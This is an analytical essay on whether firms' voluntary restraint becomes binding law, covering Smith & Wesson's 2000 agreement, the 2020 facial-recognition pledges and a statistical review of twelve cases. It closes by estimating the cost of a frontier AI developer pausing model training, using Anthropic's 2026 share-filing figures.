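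The government hoped these terms would spread. If the eight largest manufacturers agreed, smart-gun technology would go into every new firearm, not only new models. Smith & Wesson would also have to accept any stricter terms that other companies agreed to, if those companies and Smith & Wesson together accounted for at least half of American handgun sales. The parties also promised to support legislation to reduce the misuse of guns. The agreement could have become close to an industry rule without a vote in Congress, but only if competitors signed.

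None did. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement* reports that the general counsel of Glock, a rival gunmaker, joined the secret negotiations in February and left in early March, partly because he doubted that smart guns would work. Glock reconsidered for a few days after the announcement, then refused. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's main gun-rights group, called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), and many gun owners stopped buying from Smith & Wesson.

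According to audited accounts that its next owner, Saf-T-Hammer (2001), filed, Smith & Wesson's sales fell 37%, from $112.0 million in the year to April 2000 to $70.7 million the following year. The agreement came only six weeks before the end of the first year, so the two figures are close to a before-and-after comparison. The company lost $57.6 million in the second year, of which $29 million came from writing down its own book value. The Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001) reported about 125 layoffs and cited a company spokesman who put the fall in sales at roughly half.

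In May 2001 Tomkins, the British owner of Smith & Wesson, sold the company for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, a small maker of gun locks. Tomkins had paid $112 million for it in 1987, according to the Small Arms Survey (2002). The loss was somewhat smaller than these prices suggest, because the buyer also guaranteed $30 million of Smith & Wesson's debt to Tomkins.

The boycott explains only part of the decline. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that handgun sales were falling nationwide, perhaps because violent crime had dropped and fewer people wanted a gun for protection. One large Georgia shop said its sales were down by about 20%. The same percentage drop at Smith & Wesson would have left sales of about $90 million, with roughly $19 million of the decline attributable to the boycott. A single shop is a poor guide to a national market, but the calculation shows how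 much the boycott's estimated effect depends on what sales would have been without the deal.

Smith & Wesson's losses were surprising because the company did not think it had conceded much. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, examined the company's interpretation of the deal in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000). In the company's view, most of the terms described what it was already doing. It had supplied child safety locks since 1997, as had seven other manufacturers. Complying required little change, but announcing the deal hurt sales because customers who disliked gun control could buy a similar handgun from another company the same day.

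The promised legal relief never arrived either. Smith & Wesson's annual report, *Form 10-KSB* (2002), explains that nine of the eleven cities and counties had been suing the company and that none had dropped its case under the agreement. By then the new owners believed the deal was not legally binding, and HUD, now under President George W. Bush, had informally confirmed that it would not enforce it. The company warned that having to comply could hurt handgun sales, particularly because no competitor was bound by similar terms.

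Other gunmakers had found legislation a cheaper way to end the lawsuits. Thirteen states had passed laws against such suits by 2000, and about 28 had by 2002. Andrew Cuomo, who negotiated for the government as head of HUD, later wrote that manufacturers stopped negotiating because they could wait for the 2000 election and would have immunity if Bush won.

They were right to wait. *Limiting Tort Liability of Gun Manufacturers and Gun Sellers* (Cohen, 2005) describes the federal law that gave the whole industry broad protection from lawsuits over the criminal use of guns. The same law requires child safety locks on handguns, with some exceptions, so one part of what Smith & Wesson had promised became a rule for everyone five years later. But the biggest manufacturers had adopted that part before the agreement, and the law that required it was one the industry wanted.

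Smith & Wesson was developing a potential replacement, a smart gun, and had filed more than twenty related patents by 2002. A law requiring smart guns could have created a market for it, much as limits on CFCs did for DuPont's replacement refrigerants. But the gun was still a prototype, so it brought in no sales to offset those lost to the boycott. Even a finished smart gun might not have helped much, since many of the boycotters opposed gun control and would probably not have bought one. The agreement failed to spread mainly because competitors could get the same legal relief without giving anything up.

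### Facial recognition for the police

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, analyses its features and compares it with stored images (Congressional Research Service, *Facial Recognition Technology*). In June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell the software to American police. Fortune (2020) reported that IBM's decision was indefinite, while Amazon and Microsoft described theirs as temporary.

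Amazon and Microsoft linked their decisions to legislation. In statements quoted by Consumer Reports, Amazon said it hoped a one-year halt would give Congress time to "implement appropriate rules", and Microsoft said it would wait for a national law "grounded in human rights". Amazon later extended its halt indefinitely.

None of the three companies had a replacement to offer the police, but they did not need one because they earned nearly all their money from other products, such as cloud computing and business software. Microsoft gave up even less than the others. Statt reported in *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition to police* that the company was not supplying the technology to police at the time, so it lost only possible future sales. In return, the companies gained some relief from criticism by civil rights groups, politicians and their own employees.

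A legislature learns little from restraint that is cheap for the firm. In Denicolò's model of restraint as a signal, a government learns something from a firm's early switch only because the switch is expensive. A company that stops selling a product it hardly sells does not show that police forces can manage without the technology or that specialist suppliers could survive a ban. Those suppliers, including Clearview AI, kept selling, so the police could buy from them instead, and the other companies' withdrawal put little pressure on the police to accept a law.

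Members of Congress introduced a bill that June to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition, but it did not pass. In October 2023, six House Democrats reintroduced a milder bill that would have required a warrant for most police uses. Biometric Update's *More statements, legislation but little progress on facial recognition rules* called it "almost certainly doomed" in the Republican-controlled House. Federal law still did not regulate the technology in August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*.

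States have done more. Michigan Public counted 23 that had passed or expanded laws against the mass collection of faces and other biometric data. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* counts 15 that limit or ban some police uses. Montana and Utah, for example, require a warrant for most police uses, and since 2024 Maryland has restricted the technology to investigations of serious crimes, according to ID Tech Wire's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025).

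These laws bind police forces whichever company supplies them, so they limit the whole market within a state. But most are weaker than the companies' own restraint, because they let police use facial recognition under certain conditions. It is also hard to credit the companies with starting the process. San Francisco, Oakland and two cities in Massachusetts had already banned their own police from using the technology, and Washington State passed a law with Microsoft's support in March 2020, three months before the company's pledge.

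The European Union has gone further than the United States. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. It also bans companies from building databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. European officials had considered a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places by January 2020, before any of the three companies acted. The companies' promises also concerned American police, not European ones.

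The companies also had little reason to keep pressing Congress, because they had almost no stake in a federal law, just as McDonald's had almost none in a ban on foam boxes. A strict law would have stopped specialist competitors from selling to the police but would not have brought Amazon, IBM or Microsoft new customers. A permissive one might have let Amazon and Microsoft return to the market with less criticism, but that market was small compared with the rest of their business.

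## Do the cases show that the replacement made the difference?

In twelve of the cases so far, a firm or group of firms restrained itself before the law required it to. Six of those restraints became binding rules within ten years, and five of the six came from firms that had a replacement product or were developing one. Of the six restraints that did not become rules, two came from firms with a replacement.

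| Firm and restraint | Replacement owned | Ready | User-side alternative | Other stake in the rule | Other revenue | Binding rule within ten years | Years to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFCs (1988) | Yes | Partly | For some uses | Avoiding a stricter US law | About 98% | Yes | 2 |
| Johnson Wax, CFC sprays (1975) | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Unilever, microbeads (2012) | In development | No | Yes | Avoiding conflicting state laws | Nearly all | Yes | 3 |
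| 3M, PFOS (2000) | In development | No | For some uses | Little | Yes | Yes | 6 to 7 |
| StarKist, tuna caught with dolphins (1990) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same costs for rivals | Yes | Yes | 2 to 3 |
| Johnson & Johnson, talc powder (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Over 99% | No | – |
| McDonald's, foam boxes (1990) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Nearly all | No | 29, in one state |
| Cigarette makers, broadcast advertising (1969) | No | – | Not needed | Lower costs, fewer anti-smoking messages | Cigarettes | Yes | Under 1 |
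| Liggett, marketing limits (1996–97) | No | – | Not needed | Little | Cigarettes | No | 12 |
| Ethyl, lead additive (1925) | No | – | Alcohol | None | None, though its owners had some | No | About 50 |
| Smith & Wesson, gun safety terms (2000) | Prototype only | No | Rivals' guns | Recovering lost customers | Guns | No | 5, for locks only |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, facial recognition for police (2020) | No | – | Rivals' software | Almost none | Nearly all | No | – |
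| *Not counted:* Philips, light bulbs (2006) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| *Not counted:* DuPont, HFCs (2007) | In development | No | For some uses | Little | Yes | Yes | 9 |

The last two cases do not count because Philips and DuPont asked for a rule without first restraining themselves. For 3M, the first broad rule was the European Union's restriction of PFOS in December 2006; the Stockholm Convention followed in 2009. For StarKist, it was a 1992 American law banning the sale of tuna that was not dolphin-safe.

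The ten-year limit is arbitrary. It excludes the 2009 law that put federal limits on tobacco marketing, because that law came twelve years after Liggett's settlements. The two restraints from 2020 have had only six years to become law.

### The strong claim fails, with one reservation

Cigarette makers had no replacement product to sell, yet their broadcast advertising was banned, which refutes the claim that corporate self-restraint never becomes law without a replacement. If the claim is that the replacement must be ready, Unilever and 3M are also counterexamples, and DuPont nearly is.

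The cases are still consistent with a narrower claim, that restraint never becomes law when a firm gives up the product it depends on and has no replacement. But only the Ethyl case tests this claim. The cigarette makers, Liggett and Smith & Wesson all kept selling their main product, and the three technology companies gave up very little. The experts' favourable report on leaded petrol is another good explanation for the failure in Ethyl's case, so this single case is weak support for a general rule.

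### The weak claim and Fisher's exact test

The weak claim is that a replacement makes a rule likelier. The counts point that way:

| | Rule | No rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement owned or in development | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| No replacement | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Fisher's exact test, a method for small tables like this one, calculates how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong. If a replacement makes no difference and the six rules fall at random among the twelve cases, there are 924 equally likely ways for them to fall.

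- Exactly five of the rules fall on the seven firms with a replacement in 21 × 5 = 105 of those ways.
- All six fall on those firms in 7 × 1 = 7 ways.

The probability is therefore (105 + 7) / 924, or about 12%. Counting equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles it to 24%. Researchers conventionally look for a probability below 5%.

The result also depends on a few judgements about how to classify the cases.

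| Classification | Rules with a replacement | Rules without | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 12% |
| Smith & Wesson's prototype counts as a replacement | 5 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 27% |
| State laws on facial recognition count as a rule | 5 of 7 | 2 of 5 | 31% |
| Philips and DuPont's HFCs are included | 7 of 9 | 1 of 5 | 6% |
| Only a replacement that was ready or mostly ready counts | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 73% |

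When only replacements that were ready or mostly ready count, the difference disappears: half the restraints became law in each group.

### Why famous cases can mislead

Even a probability below 5% would mean little here, because these are famous cases rather than a random sample. Suppose that 100 firms with a replacement and 100 without one each give something up, and that a law follows for 10 firms in each group. The replacement makes no difference. Now suppose that historians write about these cases:

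- eight of the 10 successes with a replacement, because they make a neat story, but only two of the 10 without;
- two of the 90 failures with a replacement, and eight of the 90 without, because a company that ruins itself on principle is news.

Readers would find that restraint became law for eight of ten firms with a replacement product and two of ten without one. That finding would be false, even though Fisher's test would put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about 1%.

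This error arises when a case is well known because it had both a replacement and a successful outcome. That is likely here. People often cite DuPont because it had substitutes and a treaty followed. A preference for success stories alone would not cause the error. If historians covered most successes and few failures, but ignored replacements when choosing, cases with and without replacements would both look more successful than they were, and the comparison between them would still be fair.

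The test also wrongly treats the cases as independent. DuPont and Johnson Wax gave up the same chemicals, and Liggett belonged to the industry that had offered to stop broadcast advertising.

Finally, a rule that follows a company's restraint may not result from it. The FCC had proposed to ban cigarette commercials before the companies offered to stop. When DuPont announced its exit from CFCs, Mike Harris of its British rival ICI said it had been "quite clear" that those chemicals would eventually go. Maxwell and Briscoe report that a DuPont vice-president urged his colleagues to move quickly because he thought other producers would otherwise announce first. If he was right, another producer would have announced an exit anyway, and DuPont's decision mainly affected the timing and who got the credit.

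### Other explanations for the rules

**The threat of another law** could explain the successes nearly as well as a replacement does. DuPont expected strict American regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Oregon banned CFC sprays and New York required labels on them around the time Johnson Wax gave up CFCs. The cosmetics companies faced a growing set of conflicting state laws. All of these firms also had replacements or were developing them, so their cases can't be used to separate the two explanations. The cigarette makers' case can, because they faced a threat but had no replacement, and a rule followed. Johnson & Johnson had a replacement and faced little threat of a ban, and no rule followed.

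But some threats came to nothing. Several cities had restricted foam packaging before McDonald's acted, and New York City had banned leaded petrol before Ethyl suspended sales. An industry can tolerate a few local bans more easily than a federal agency's proposal or new laws in eight states.

**Litigation** explains why some firms limited their own products, but not why rules followed. Liggett, Smith & Wesson and Johnson & Johnson all faced large numbers of lawsuits, and none of their limits became a general law within ten years. Only Johnson & Johnson had a replacement, so having one made no visible difference among the firms under the heaviest legal pressure. Lawsuits can also end in a settlement, or in a law that gives the industry immunity, without producing a rule on the product.

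A dramatic scientific finding helps to explain the ozone rules. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the ozone "hole" attracted attention that a gradual decline never could have, even though scientists had not yet agreed on its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Ethyl, the most useful contrast, had no replacement, but the experts also found no good reason for a ban, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. The cigarette makers had no replacement either, and the evidence against smoking was strong. But the Surgeon General's report came out in 1964, five years before their offer, so it doesn't explain the timing of the ban.

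Having **few producers** was neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban, though it should make a rule easier to negotiate. Six companies sold more than 99% of American cigarettes, as Doron reports in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, and CFCs also had few major producers. But Congress easily banned cosmetics with microbeads, which many companies sold. Ethyl was a single company selling a single additive, yet no ban came for decades.

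**A small loss to users** fits the outcomes in the table at least as well as a replacement does. In all six cases that led to a rule, most users gave up little. Refrigerant was a small part of the price of a new refrigerator, and smokers lost nothing when the commercials stopped. Many gun owners and police forces, by contrast, thought they had a lot to lose. But users would also have lost little from a ban on talc powder or foam boxes, so a small loss to users does not produce a rule by itself. It probably works by reducing opposition. Maxwell and Briscoe make a similar point when they contrast ozone with climate change, where they expected the costs of action to be concentrated.

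**Chance** events that did not depend on progress in substitute research also mattered. Dugoua summarises an account by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator at Montreal, who stressed that the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan unexpectedly overruled his administration to approve the treaty. He had twice had skin cancer removed, which may have influenced him. Britain, the strongest European opponent, had also just handed over the European Community's presidency, leaving countries that favoured a limit to lead the negotiations.

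### When an expected rule creates the replacement

The replacement can also result from the rule. A company that expects a limit has a reason to develop something it will be allowed to sell. DuPont stopped its research on CFC substitutes when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when regulation looked likely again.

A simple example shows how this could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose ten firms each face an 80% chance of a rule, and eight of them develop a replacement. Ten others each face a 20% chance, and two of them develop one. On average, 68% of the firms with a replacement will end up with a rule, compared with 32% of those without, even if lawmakers pay no attention to replacements.

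The cases fit this explanation well. Johnson Wax, StarKist, Johnson & Johnson and McDonald's could switch to something already available, so the prospect of a rule can't have created it. Two of these four companies' restraints became law. The main replacements that DuPont, Unilever and 3M needed were still unfinished, and all three companies' restraints became law. But this pattern may also arise because a firm with an expensive, unfinished replacement needs a rule to sell it. Seven cases are too few to choose between the two explanations.

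Some rules prompt little research. Dugoua finds few patents or articles on the leading CFC substitutes in the years after the American aerosol ban. Companies could meet that ban with cheap products they already had, such as pump sprays, while the substitutes she tracks were for foam, refrigeration and solvents. A rule is more likely to lead to a new replacement when companies can't comply cheaply with existing products.

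Dugoua also uses this effect to answer the game-theory prediction that countries reach environmental agreements only when the cost of complying is low. In her view, governments signed at Montreal because they *expected* the cost to be low, and companies then had to do the research that lowered it. If she is right, a treaty needs at most a believable prospect of a replacement before it is signed.

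### Does voluntary restraint reduce support for a law?

Self-restraint could also make a rule less likely by making it look unnecessary. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, a regulator and activists who can organise a boycott. In the model, when there is a regulator, the firm restrains itself to head off regulation, and the activists keep up their boycott to make regulation more likely.

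In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether this tactic could succeed. In experiments, they described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to voters, environmental activists and government officials, then measured how much regulation people wanted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

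Later experiments on the public found much less. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two studies with more than 2,800 participants in total, using samples designed to represent the American population. In the first, they told some participants about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and did not mention the pledges to others. They also told some that the company supported a bottle-deposit bill, some that it opposed the bill, and others nothing about its position. The pledges made no statistically significant difference to support for the bill. They improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola but did not make the company more persuasive for or against the bill.

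In the second study, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose a less familiar subject, insecticides that harm bees, and described Walmart's efforts to reduce their use. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 *higher* (one-seventh of a standard deviation) among people told about these efforts than among people who were not. When the same people were asked before and after the description, their support rose by about 5 points.

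The researchers also repeated the 2018 test of industry-wide action and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, and the drop was only marginally significant.

The overall effects may be small because two larger effects nearly cancel out. People who heard about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose a law, a belief associated with more support for one. But they also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support. Dana and Nadler (2019) consider a similar pair of possible opposing effects in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, using examples such as cage-free eggs.

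An experiment shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, described in *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), had results consistent with the Walmart study. Offering people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund did not reduce their political donations to the cause or their intention to vote for the law, and may have increased their support slightly. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. But these people were making their own green investments rather than hearing about a company's restraint.

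Voluntary action probably has little effect on what the general public wants. The finding about activists and officials is harder to dismiss, because Kim and colleagues did not retest those groups, which have more influence over most bills than voters do. Still, Congress acted in both cases, even though the cigarette makers made their offer together and most large cosmetics companies promised to give up microbeads.

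None of these experiments varied whether the company had a replacement, so they can't show whether having one would change the result. A replacement could plausibly both raise and lower support for a law. A cheap one makes a law look easy to obey but also unnecessary, since other companies may switch anyway. An expensive one makes the case for a law clearer, because rivals who keep selling the old product can undercut the company that stopped. A company that stops with nothing else to sell may convince people both that the danger is serious and that a ban would be costly. Researchers could test this by describing the same restraint to all participants and telling only half of them that a replacement exists.

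### A stake in the rule

Two industries changed their position on a rule while their access to replacements changed little. DuPont had several candidates to replace CFCs in 1980, when it helped organise opposition to regulation, and had made little further progress by 1986, when it supported an international limit. The prospect of strict American regulation had changed between those years. The big cigarette makers never had a replacement. In 1997 they supported a federal law that would have limited their liability, and in 1998 they turned against a version that would have cost them more and protected them less.

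In both cases, the companies' support changed with their stake in the rule. The evidence therefore best fits the claim that a firm will push to make its own restraint law when it has such a stake. The stake can come from a replacement product, but also from other sources, such as lower costs, weaker competition or relief from worse laws. Even DuPont may have had a stake apart from its replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe note that outsiders might have seen its proposed cap on CFCs as a way to prop up the price of a poorly performing product.

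This claim concerns what firms support, but a law can pass without their help. Johnson Wax had already moved to cheaper propellants and 3M had left the PFOS market, so neither had much to gain from binding its rivals. Governments restricted the products they had given up anyway. A firm's stake in binding its rivals matters more when the industry is strong enough to block a law. According to Doron, the anti-cigarette group in the House of Representatives never had more than forty members, so it could not have passed the advertising ban alone.

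One objection is that this version is too loose to be refuted. Almost any law helps a company in some way, so someone looking back can almost always find a benefit and call it a stake in the law.

The solution is to estimate each company's financial stake from evidence that predates the vote. For the advertising ban, Doron cites a 1968 report by the investment firm Smith Barney, which calculated that a ban that year would have raised earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at Liggett and Lorillard. Industry-wide advertising spending did fall by $80 million in 1971. It would count against the claim if companies regularly campaigned for rules that their own forecasts showed would cost them money, or fought rules that those forecasts showed would raise their profits.

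Share prices provide another test, but they don't settle the matter for the advertising ban, because Lamdin's results conflict with those of an earlier study. Estimating in advance what the company would have earned without the rule is the hardest part. DuPont's stake in 1986 looks large if a harsh American law was otherwise likely, and much smaller if it wasn't.

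## What would a frontier AI developer sell during a pause?

A frontier developer could still sell its existing models during any kind of pause except a halt to sales.

The old models would not earn money forever, though. How long they did would depend on what rivals did during the pause. The pause would be profitable only if the developer saved enough by not building the next model. Anthropic's recent accounts allow a rough estimate.

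### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.286 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The $8.945 billion covers the computing power Anthropic uses to develop models and to run them for customers. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of this expense went on serving customers and most went on research and development.

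The cost of serving customers was $2.4 billion, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports. That is about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. (Kahn also gives a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing. Since this is more than the company's whole computing bill, it probably includes salaries and other research costs.)

Outsiders' earlier estimates differed widely. In May, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's margin on running its models had risen from 38% to more than 70%, according to R&D World. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put the second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. The two firms may have counted different costs, but the filing suggests that even SemiAnalysis's figure was somewhat low.

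Selling an existing model is therefore very profitable, and most of the profit goes into building the next one. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Excluding share-based pay and some charitable gifts, it made a profit of $1.6 billion.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter exceeded its revenue in the whole first half. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted profit margin of 11%. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts spending on computing and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion.

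| Anthropic, 2026 | First half | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | Nearly $10 billion |
| Part spent on serving customers | $2.4 billion | About $2.7 billion, if the share was the same |
| Adjusted profit | $1.6 billion | About $1.8 billion |

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, so it spent $2.60 for each dollar it earned. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown a great deal since, and by July 2026 they were together earning at a rate of about $100 billion a year, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang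 and Patel, 2026).

### How quickly would customers leave?

Anthropic's customers can leave easily. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let them cut their use or stop with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered, which is less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter rate.

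Revenue is also concentrated among a few customers. Nolan reports that the five largest provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it.

Switching may be getting easier too. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, discusses the "harness", the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task. Earlier in the year, he had argued that developers would earn high profits because a model and its harness work best when one company builds both, but he is now less sure. Microsoft, a large customer, has built a harness that can switch between Microsoft's own models, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and those that anyone can download.

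More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). This figure is better read as a pessimistic limit on how fast a company's revenue might fall without a new model than as a forecast. Customers move to Anthropic's latest model partly because Anthropic offers it, and many would stay with the old one if there were nothing newer.

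The third quarter of 2026 gives milder evidence. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality, that users disliked several of them and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 45% that quarter, after rising by almost 150% in the previous one. Falling behind seems to have slowed its growth without driving away many customers. But Anthropic was still releasing models, and businesses everywhere were buying more AI, so a company that had stopped releasing them would probably have done worse.

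PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, has a half-life of 6 to 12 months. Customers stay longer than that because of switching costs.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would put pressure on prices even if every frontier developer paused. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the leading models by about three months on average. A developer may have to charge less once a free model is as good as its own. If Anthropic halved its prices and sold the same amount, each dollar of revenue would become 50 cents, and what was left after serving costs would fall from 85 cents to 35 cents, a drop of nearly 60%.

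### When would a lone pause start to lose money?

Consider a company of about Anthropic's size that stops training while its rivals continue. The example rests on five assumptions:

- Revenue is $5.6 billion a month, Anthropic's average in the third quarter, and would have stayed there without the pause.
- Serving customers costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so each dollar of lost revenue costs the company 85 cents.
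- Research computing costs $2.4 billion a month. This is Anthropic's third-quarter bill, less the same share for serving customers as in the first half.
- During the pause, revenue falls by the same percentage every month, starting with the first.
- All other costs stay the same.

Suppose revenue falls by 10% a month. In the first month the company loses about $0.5 billion in earnings and saves $2.4 billion. By the seventh month revenue has fallen by more than half, and the company is losing slightly more each month than it saves. The early savings cover these losses until about the fourteenth month, after which the company is worse off than if it had never paused.

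But the company might save much less than $2.4 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic has signed $630 billion of computing contracts and can't cancel 70% of them by value. If it also couldn't cancel 70% of its research computing, a pause would save only about $0.7 billion a month.

| Fall in revenue each month | Revenue falls by about half in | Pause has cost more than it saved by: all research computing saved | Only 30% saved |
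|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 to 14 months | Month 31 | Month 6 |
| 10% | 6 to 7 months | Month 14 | Month 3 |
| 24% | 2 to 3 months | Month 5 | Month 1 |

The first two rates roughly match the ends of PitchBook's range, though PitchBook was estimating how long a technical lead lasts rather than how long customers stay. The third would cut revenue by about 80% in six months, which is the pessimistic reading of Azhar's figure.

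A company that couldn't cancel its computing contracts might still use the machines it had reserved for training to serve more customers. Thompson argues that AI agents, which carry out long tasks for users, need so much computing that the world will use all the capacity now being built. If the paused company could find those customers, its position would be closer to the one in the third column, but it would be looking for them just as its models were falling behind.

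The example leaves out growth, which matters a great deal. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 13% a month in the third quarter. Suppose it would have kept growing at that rate, but a pause held it at its starting level without driving any customers away. Even if the company saved everything it spent on research computing, the pause would have cost more than it saved by the sixth month. This probably overstates the loss, because some growth comes from businesses that are just starting to use existing models. Anthropic also told investors that it expects its growth to slow.

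Halting a model's release saves much less than halting its training because the developer has already paid for the model. If revenue fell by 10% a month, a three-month delay would cost about $2.7 billion, nearly a fifth of what the company would otherwise have earned after the cost of serving its models. The delay might cost almost nothing if no rival released a better model in that time.

A halt to sales would remove the whole $5.6 billion a month, but it would not necessarily bankrupt Anthropic quickly. Tully reports that the company holds $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its third-quarter margin implies spending of about $5 billion a month, and at that rate its reserves would last about two years. However, its spending is due to rise steeply because it has $441 billion in contracts it can't cancel.

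### Does slowing down suit the developers?

Several commentators think it does. Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, believes that Amodei's concern about safety is sincere, but argues that slowing down would also solve problems that rapid model improvement creates for frontier developers. One is what he calls a capability overhang: models already have abilities that few customers have learned to use. A slower pace would give customers time to catch up.

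Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, objects to what the developers want in return for slowing down. He said the companies could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and to stop seeking a government approval process. He thinks product liability and market pressure already give them reason to be careful.

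A company could gain from a slowdown if its rivals joined it. The company in the example above earns $4.8 billion a month after serving costs and spends $2.4 billion of it on research computing. If all its rivals stopped training too, its customers stayed and it could cancel its contracts, it would save the full $2.4 billion, which would double what it had left each month before other costs. In the terms used earlier, R would be greater than N, and the company would have a financial reason to support a rule even without a replacement product. Cigarette makers similarly saved money when a law stopped all of them from advertising on television.

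This makes Thompson and Albergotti's argument about a joint slowdown plausible and Sacks's suspicion of an antitrust exemption reasonable. Companies that may lawfully agree on how fast to improve their products could also find it easier to keep prices up. But Sacks's advice to slow down alone doesn't account for the losses in the table, since a developer that took it would lose customers to rivals still building more capable models.

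The comparison with cigarette advertising holds only if new models mostly move customers between developers rather than attract new customers. In the example, research pays for itself if it raises revenue by more than about half. Anthropic's revenue has risen 14-fold in a year, and so far the market looks nothing like a fixed number of smokers choosing between brands. A long joint pause would therefore probably cost the developers money unless growth was about to slow sharply anyway, though a short one might cost them little.

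Sacks also accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a reposted Fortune newsletter, Amodei replies that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. These exemptions answer the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but the few largest developers might still benefit from a limit on how hard they compete with one another.

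There are also signs that talk of slowing down hurts developers commercially. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges have worried some of the start-ups that buy from them. A start-up may well have planned its product around a better model arriving next year. Hornstein adds that the effect on the two companies' planned share sales is unclear.

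In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, R&D World reported. It made slowing down conditional on agreement from other developers around the world and some means of enforcement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Critics have long called such warnings "doom marketing", since they also advertise how powerful the product is.

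Anthropic's message to investors in October was similar. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as ruling out slowing down alone, apart from a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He writes that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Kahn quotes a warning about the computing contracts: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A long pause by Anthropic alone would clearly conflict with that growth.

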